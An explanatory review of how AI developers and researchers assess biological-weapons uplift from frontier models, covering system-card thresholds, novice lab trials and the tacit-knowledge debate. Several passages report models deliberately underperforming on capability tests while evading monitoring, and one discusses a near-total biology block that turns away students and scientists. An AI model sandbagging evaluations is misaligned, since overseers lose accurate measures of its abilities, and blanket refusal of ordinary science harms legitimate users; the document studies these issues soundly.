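### Where the tests still matter in 2026

Developers still rely on capability tests, but mostly to show that a model falls short of a higher threshold. OpenAI's lower threshold, High, covers models that can meaningfully help novices create known threats. Its upper threshold, Critical, covers models that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or can complete the whole engineering process without a person. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, has separate tests for each threshold.

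For the High threshold, OpenAI used four tests of laboratory knowledge. It set marks based on experts' scores, usually the score that only the top fifth reach. Because GPT-6 Astra refused some questions, OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | OpenAI's mark | Score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
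| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether the model passes the tacit knowledge test depends on how one treats refusals. The test has 60 questions, so the two percentages correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 mistakes. The score of 63% counts refusals as wrong answers and is below the mark, but leaving them out gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is above it.

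Scores on ProtocolQA depend heavily on the test's format. In 2024, o1-preview scored 81% on the multiple-choice version. Two years later, GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model, scored about half that when it had to write its own answers. This was below the expert mark, but OpenAI did not use it as evidence of safety. With the model above the marks on the other three tests, OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, adding that laboratory studies might eventually change this conclusion. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the four tests because they may be saturated.

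This is a much better report than the one on o1-preview. OpenAI gives the human comparison for every test and describes how it obtained each one. But it gives no rule for combining the results, so it is unclear whether scores above the mark on two tests would have led to the same decision.

OpenAI still relies on a model failing tests to rule out its Critical threshold. It used four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, three of them based on unpublished data. GPT-6 Astra scored below the mark on all four, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. The model scored 0.53 against a mark of 0.60 when predicting whether altered versions of a virus shell used in gene therapy would assemble properly. The best version scored 0.40, also against 0.60, when predicting how small changes affect a human protein. The other two results were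 further from their marks.

Righetti's questions about o1-preview apply here too. OpenAI argues that the protein test is more constrained than designing something new, so a poor result may indicate limited ability. That is reasonable, but 0.53 is not a clear failure when the threshold is 0.60 and nobody knows exactly where it should be. OpenAI describes its thresholds as preliminary and says those for the three new tests were hard to set. It based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

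The failures are also weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill if it refused to answer or deliberately underperformed. OpenAI dealt with refusals by testing a version trained to answer everything. But when OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. That set-up was artificial, and OpenAI did not report that the model had done this on the biology tests.

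A score can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons, as happened with an older test that OpenAI has now retired. The model had to find which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some versions of the model worked out from the name of a setting in the test's software that exactly one would. A model that knew this could get 20% of the problems right by guessing, and OpenAI's threshold for concern was only 30%. GPT-6 Astra scored 0%, while its predecessor had scored 7.6%. It seems unlikely that the newer model had become worse at biology.

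In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) again had separate evaluations for High and Critical, and the company placed both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at High. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, that results on the High tests declined slightly and those on the Critical tests improved slightly overall. He doubted that the models belonged at Critical but was not confident, partly because they might have been underperforming on purpose.

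OpenAI also had two leading experts in pandemic science try to get ideas for new threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. They used short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might. According to the system card, as quoted by Turner, they found that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This test comes closer to the Critical threshold than a prediction test does, because it concerns originality. But it was a pilot with two people, and because they imitated an attacker without expertise, it is weaker evidence of what an expert could do with the model.

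Anthropic similarly divides the risk into two thresholds. CB-1 covers a model that can meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 covers a model that can replace the rare expertise that limits the development of novel weapons. Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but Anthropic thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

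Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 partly by comparing it with Mythos 5. It judged that Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than the earlier model and gave it ASL-3 protections. Such a comparison takes little work and is often sensible, but any mistake in the assessment of Mythos 5 carries over to the conclusion about Opus 5, and Anthropic had been less sure than usual about that assessment.

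Anthropic was firmer about the lower threshold, CB-1, with Mythos 5.1. It had "treated" Mythos 5 and Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, but it judged that Mythos 5.1 has them. It again concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that the CB-2 finding depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The last new automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of was an RNA design task, which Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Tests with people can capture more of what an expert does, but they are slow to repeat, and Anthropic releases new models every few months.

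### Precaution and secrecy

Anthropic argues in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmful requests are difficult to tell from harmless ones, because sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. As a precaution, Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so that it could offer the model for other uses without first solving the problem of telling these requests apart.

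This is a strong argument for someone who thinks the harm could be enormous. But most people who ask about biology are students, patients or scientists, and such a broad block denies them help in order to stop very few attackers. Better tests could help developers refuse these people less often by showing which kinds of help matter to an attacker.

Developers also have a good reason to withhold some of their evidence. Turner quotes OpenAI's explanation that publishing specific findings from the exercise with the two pandemic experts could draw attention to harmful biological insights. A list of the questions a model answered most usefully would pose a similar problem.

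Ho and Berg accept that some secrecy is necessary, but point out that companies also leave out facts that would not help an attacker, such as the range of possible scores or who did the red-teaming. Readers have reason to want these details because companies have a financial incentive to play down a model's abilities.

Outside testing partly gets around the problem, because an evaluator can examine sensitive results without publishing them. SecureBio chose its own methods when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. Eighteen days is enough time to run question sets and have virologists probe the model, but far too little for a laboratory trial with novices.

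## Trials of whether people do better with AI

The largest laboratory trial with novices so far ran for eight weeks, and a team of four worked on it for more than a year. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Righetti was one of the senior authors. The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for it but had no authority over the design. Earlier laboratory studies were brief, had ten or fewer participants, or both.

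*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the people who marked the samples did not know which group they came from.

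The trial reported in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* had five tasks. Three core tasks together stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus was harmless and participants did each task separately. The trial was less demanding than the one Righetti proposed in 2024, because participants did not have to find equipment or set up a laboratory. The paper gives the success rates for each task.

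| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row gives the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had specified in advance. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks, and the difference was not significant.

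### What nine successes can show

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That interval includes both a cut of about three-quarters and an increase from the internet group's 6.6% to about 17%. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, its success rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the internet group's.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% of people would succeed without AI and 40% with it. The 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists whom Parry and colleagues surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. Far fewer people succeeded, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here would mean a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

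A trial that finds "no significant difference" may still have missed a real one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends equivalence tests, in which researchers name the smallest effect that would worry them and check whether the data exclude it. The interval from the Active Site trial excludes a fivefold increase, the threshold Anthropic used in its text-based trial, but not a doubling, so the result of such a test would depend on the effect chosen.

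Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. (This range has the same upper end as the earlier one by coincidence.) For the core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. Active Site quotes the range for the core tasks in its summary, which makes the main result look more precise than the raw counts do. The model gains precision by assuming, reasonably for laboratory skills, that performance on one task helps predict performance on the others.

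The AI group also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so an early lead carries over to later steps. When the researchers looked only at how far each person got, they put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

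Hong and colleagues interpret these results as a modest benefit, which seems the natural reading, but it applies to mid-2025 models used by people who had four hours of training in how to use them. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph of a failed experiment is an obvious thing to ask a model about. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

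### A larger effect on computer tasks

Novices gained much more from AI when they worked entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, people with AI were about 3.6 times as accurate as people without it. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the phrase, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so the 5% accuracy of people without AI means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. Multiplying that by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. The correction is small, but it matters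 when comparing the result with Active Site's 1.4, which is a ratio of success rates.

Only part of the study by Zhang and colleagues was a randomised trial. They randomly assigned 47 people with science and programming backgrounds to work with or without AI, usually on a single long task. Another ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered shorter questions, alternating between working with and without AI.

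On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, compared with 22% for virologists. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49% by itself and novices with AI scored 25%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study compare people using AI with the model alone, because this helps to show whether people are working with the model or just passing on its answers. Novices in this study could have improved their scores a great deal by copying the model's answers, but in a laboratory they would still have to carry out its advice.

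AI gave no advantage on a long virology design task, where people scored 58% without it and 53% with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave everyone the key scientific paper. If they are right, much of AI's help on such a task comes from finding the right source. Mistakes in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the task, so it is weak evidence about whether AI helps.

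Older studies of written plans found little uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites two that used models from before 2025. In an OpenAI study of 100 people, GPT-4 produced at most a mild and non-significant improvement. An exercise by the research institute RAND found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans. According to the review, the newer results suggest that AI may help much more with digital work than with physical work. That may be true, but the two are hard to separate, since a laboratory experiment can fail because someone planned it badly at a computer.

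### Why novices failed at the DNA task

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND found that this had happened to many people in the Active Site trial. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They began with the DNA task, the only one on which the AI group did worse. Before any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and a suitable way to join them, a part of the task that models should have been good at.

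In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, 56 of them requested the right ones, and 12 completed the task. This implied a success rate of 21% (12 of 56) at the hands-on step, which made poor hands-on skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues reclassified everyone by what they used in their last attempt, because many of the 56 had requested several pieces that happened to include the right ones and then used the wrong ones. By this count, 33 people had the right pieces and 29 of those also had a method that could work, so the success rate at the hands-on step was 41% (12 of 29).

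Rodriguez and colleagues say that the rate "could be as high as" 41%, because nobody knows how the other 31 people would have done with a workable plan. Those who got the plan right may have been more careful or more skilled in the lab, in which case the others would have succeeded less often. The sample is also small. Even if the two groups were equally careful and skilled, 12 successes out of 29 would be compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 59%.

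On the optimistic assumption that all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the DNA task, or 32% instead of 16%. This would have had a limited effect on the trial's main result, because completing all three core tasks required producing the virus, and only 18% of the AI group did so. Better advice about DNA could have raised that 18% only indirectly, for example by leaving people more time for the virus task.

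Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models handled badly written questions much worse. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. This prediction is plausible and specific enough for a new trial to test. But a model's correct answers to old questions asked by researchers don't show that it can help a novice complete a task.

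### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Sceptics argue that even the best instructions leave out the practical skill that matters most in a laboratory. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by failing repeatedly under an experienced mentor. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* gives an example from the Soviet weapons programme. A factory in Kazakhstan received detailed procedures and samples for a weapon designed in Russia, but took five years to produce it. The designers had to come and work alongside the staff, and adapting the process to the site took three of those years.

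Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that some know-how belongs to a team and disappears when its members separate. She also argues that step-by-step help from AI can't remove the need for expertise, because a novice can't tell when the help is wrong.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that people use “tacit knowledge” for skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but think the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills. As evidence that many people have those skills, they cite the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a biological engineering competition, each year. SecureBio has also found that scientists tend to overestimate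 how hard it is to put their knowledge into words.

The Active Site trial supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills. Growing human cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge whether the cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. Yet 55% of the internet group grew them without one, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. This is better evidence than the iGEM figure, since iGEM students usually have teachers and teammates.

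The results also support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's point about bad advice. Of the 60 people who requested materials for the DNA task, 31 ended with a plan that could not work. The models had often given incorrect advice, and these people had evidently failed to correct it. But if novices' failure to correct bad advice is what protects against misuse, that protection will weaken as models make fewer mistakes.

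Success rates on the virus task were low in both groups, which fits the sceptics' view better, but eight weeks may also have been too short. Jia and colleagues themselves allow weeks to months for people to learn to carry out a whole procedure without missing steps. The trial can't test the larger claim about teams and factories, because its participants worked alone, on separate tasks, in a laboratory that someone else had equipped.

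### Trials and release decisions

Four frontier models launched during the Active Site trial, and the paper came out six months after the trial ended, too late to inform any of those releases. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some outside testers were getting only days with a model before its release, down from weeks.

In February 2026, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Righetti proposed running trials on a schedule separate from model releases, perhaps twice a year. Developers would still use cheaper tests for each release, and the trials would check whether their results could be trusted. A trial might therefore reveal that a model already on the market was more dangerous than its developer had thought. Righetti considers this tolerable if misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the developer can still strengthen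 its safeguards, which it can't do once it has let people download the model's weights.

The plan also depends on having safeguards ready. Righetti says recent classifiers probably took teams of engineers months to build. Before a trial finds a problem, Righetti urges, companies should develop such safeguards and think about which results would require them. Using the safeguards early would also give companies time to reduce mistaken refusals of ordinary scientific questions.

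SecureBio's idea of matching benchmarks to the records of a trial would serve the same purpose. SecureBio ranks trials with people as stronger evidence about biological risk than tests of models, and tests of models as stronger than theoretical arguments. Only an attack or a near miss would be more conclusive than a trial, and even then investigators might struggle to show that AI had made the difference. SecureBio uses the term "correlates of uplift" for the test scores that it hopes will predict results in people. The term comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured immune responses to estimate how well a vaccine will protect people.

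Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a way to calculate such predictions. Researchers would estimate uplift as a weighted sum of a model's benchmark scores:

uplift = b₁ × score₁ + b₂ × score₂ + … + bₙ × scoreₙ

The weights b₁ to bₙ would come from past trials, which are scarce. If each trial supplies one measurement of uplift, a formula with five benchmarks needs at least five trials to determine the weights, and more to check the predictions. At two trials a year, that would take over two and a half years, and some of the benchmarks would probably saturate in the meantime. Comparing specific mistakes, as Rodriguez and colleagues did, requires less data and seems a more realistic place to start.

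Righetti and SecureBio disagree somewhat about how the cost of trials compares with that of benchmarks. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Righetti considers that total comparable to the cost of leading benchmarks, estimating $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. SecureBio puts a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and an adequate trial at millions. Righetti's estimate for the virology test falls within SecureBio's range for benchmarks, but the estimate for LAB-Bench is far above it. Benchmarks are cheap to rerun, though Righetti points out that they lose much of their value once models beat the experts, often within months.

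A more conclusive trial would also have to be larger, or last long enough for more people to succeed. At Active Site's success rates, a trial would need about 320 people per group, by a standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. That is more than four times as many as Active Site's trial had. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so the larger trial need not cost four times as much, and considers the shortage of people who can run such trials the bigger obstacle.

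Even a much larger trial of this kind would leave out people who already have some expertise. SecureBio's author guesses that the first person to misuse AI for a biological attack will be someone who could almost have done it without AI. Developers' upper thresholds, which concern novel weapons, also depend largely on what AI adds to expert work. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now, because such trials will be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, the work needs closer oversight, and success is difficult to define when the task is to invent something new.
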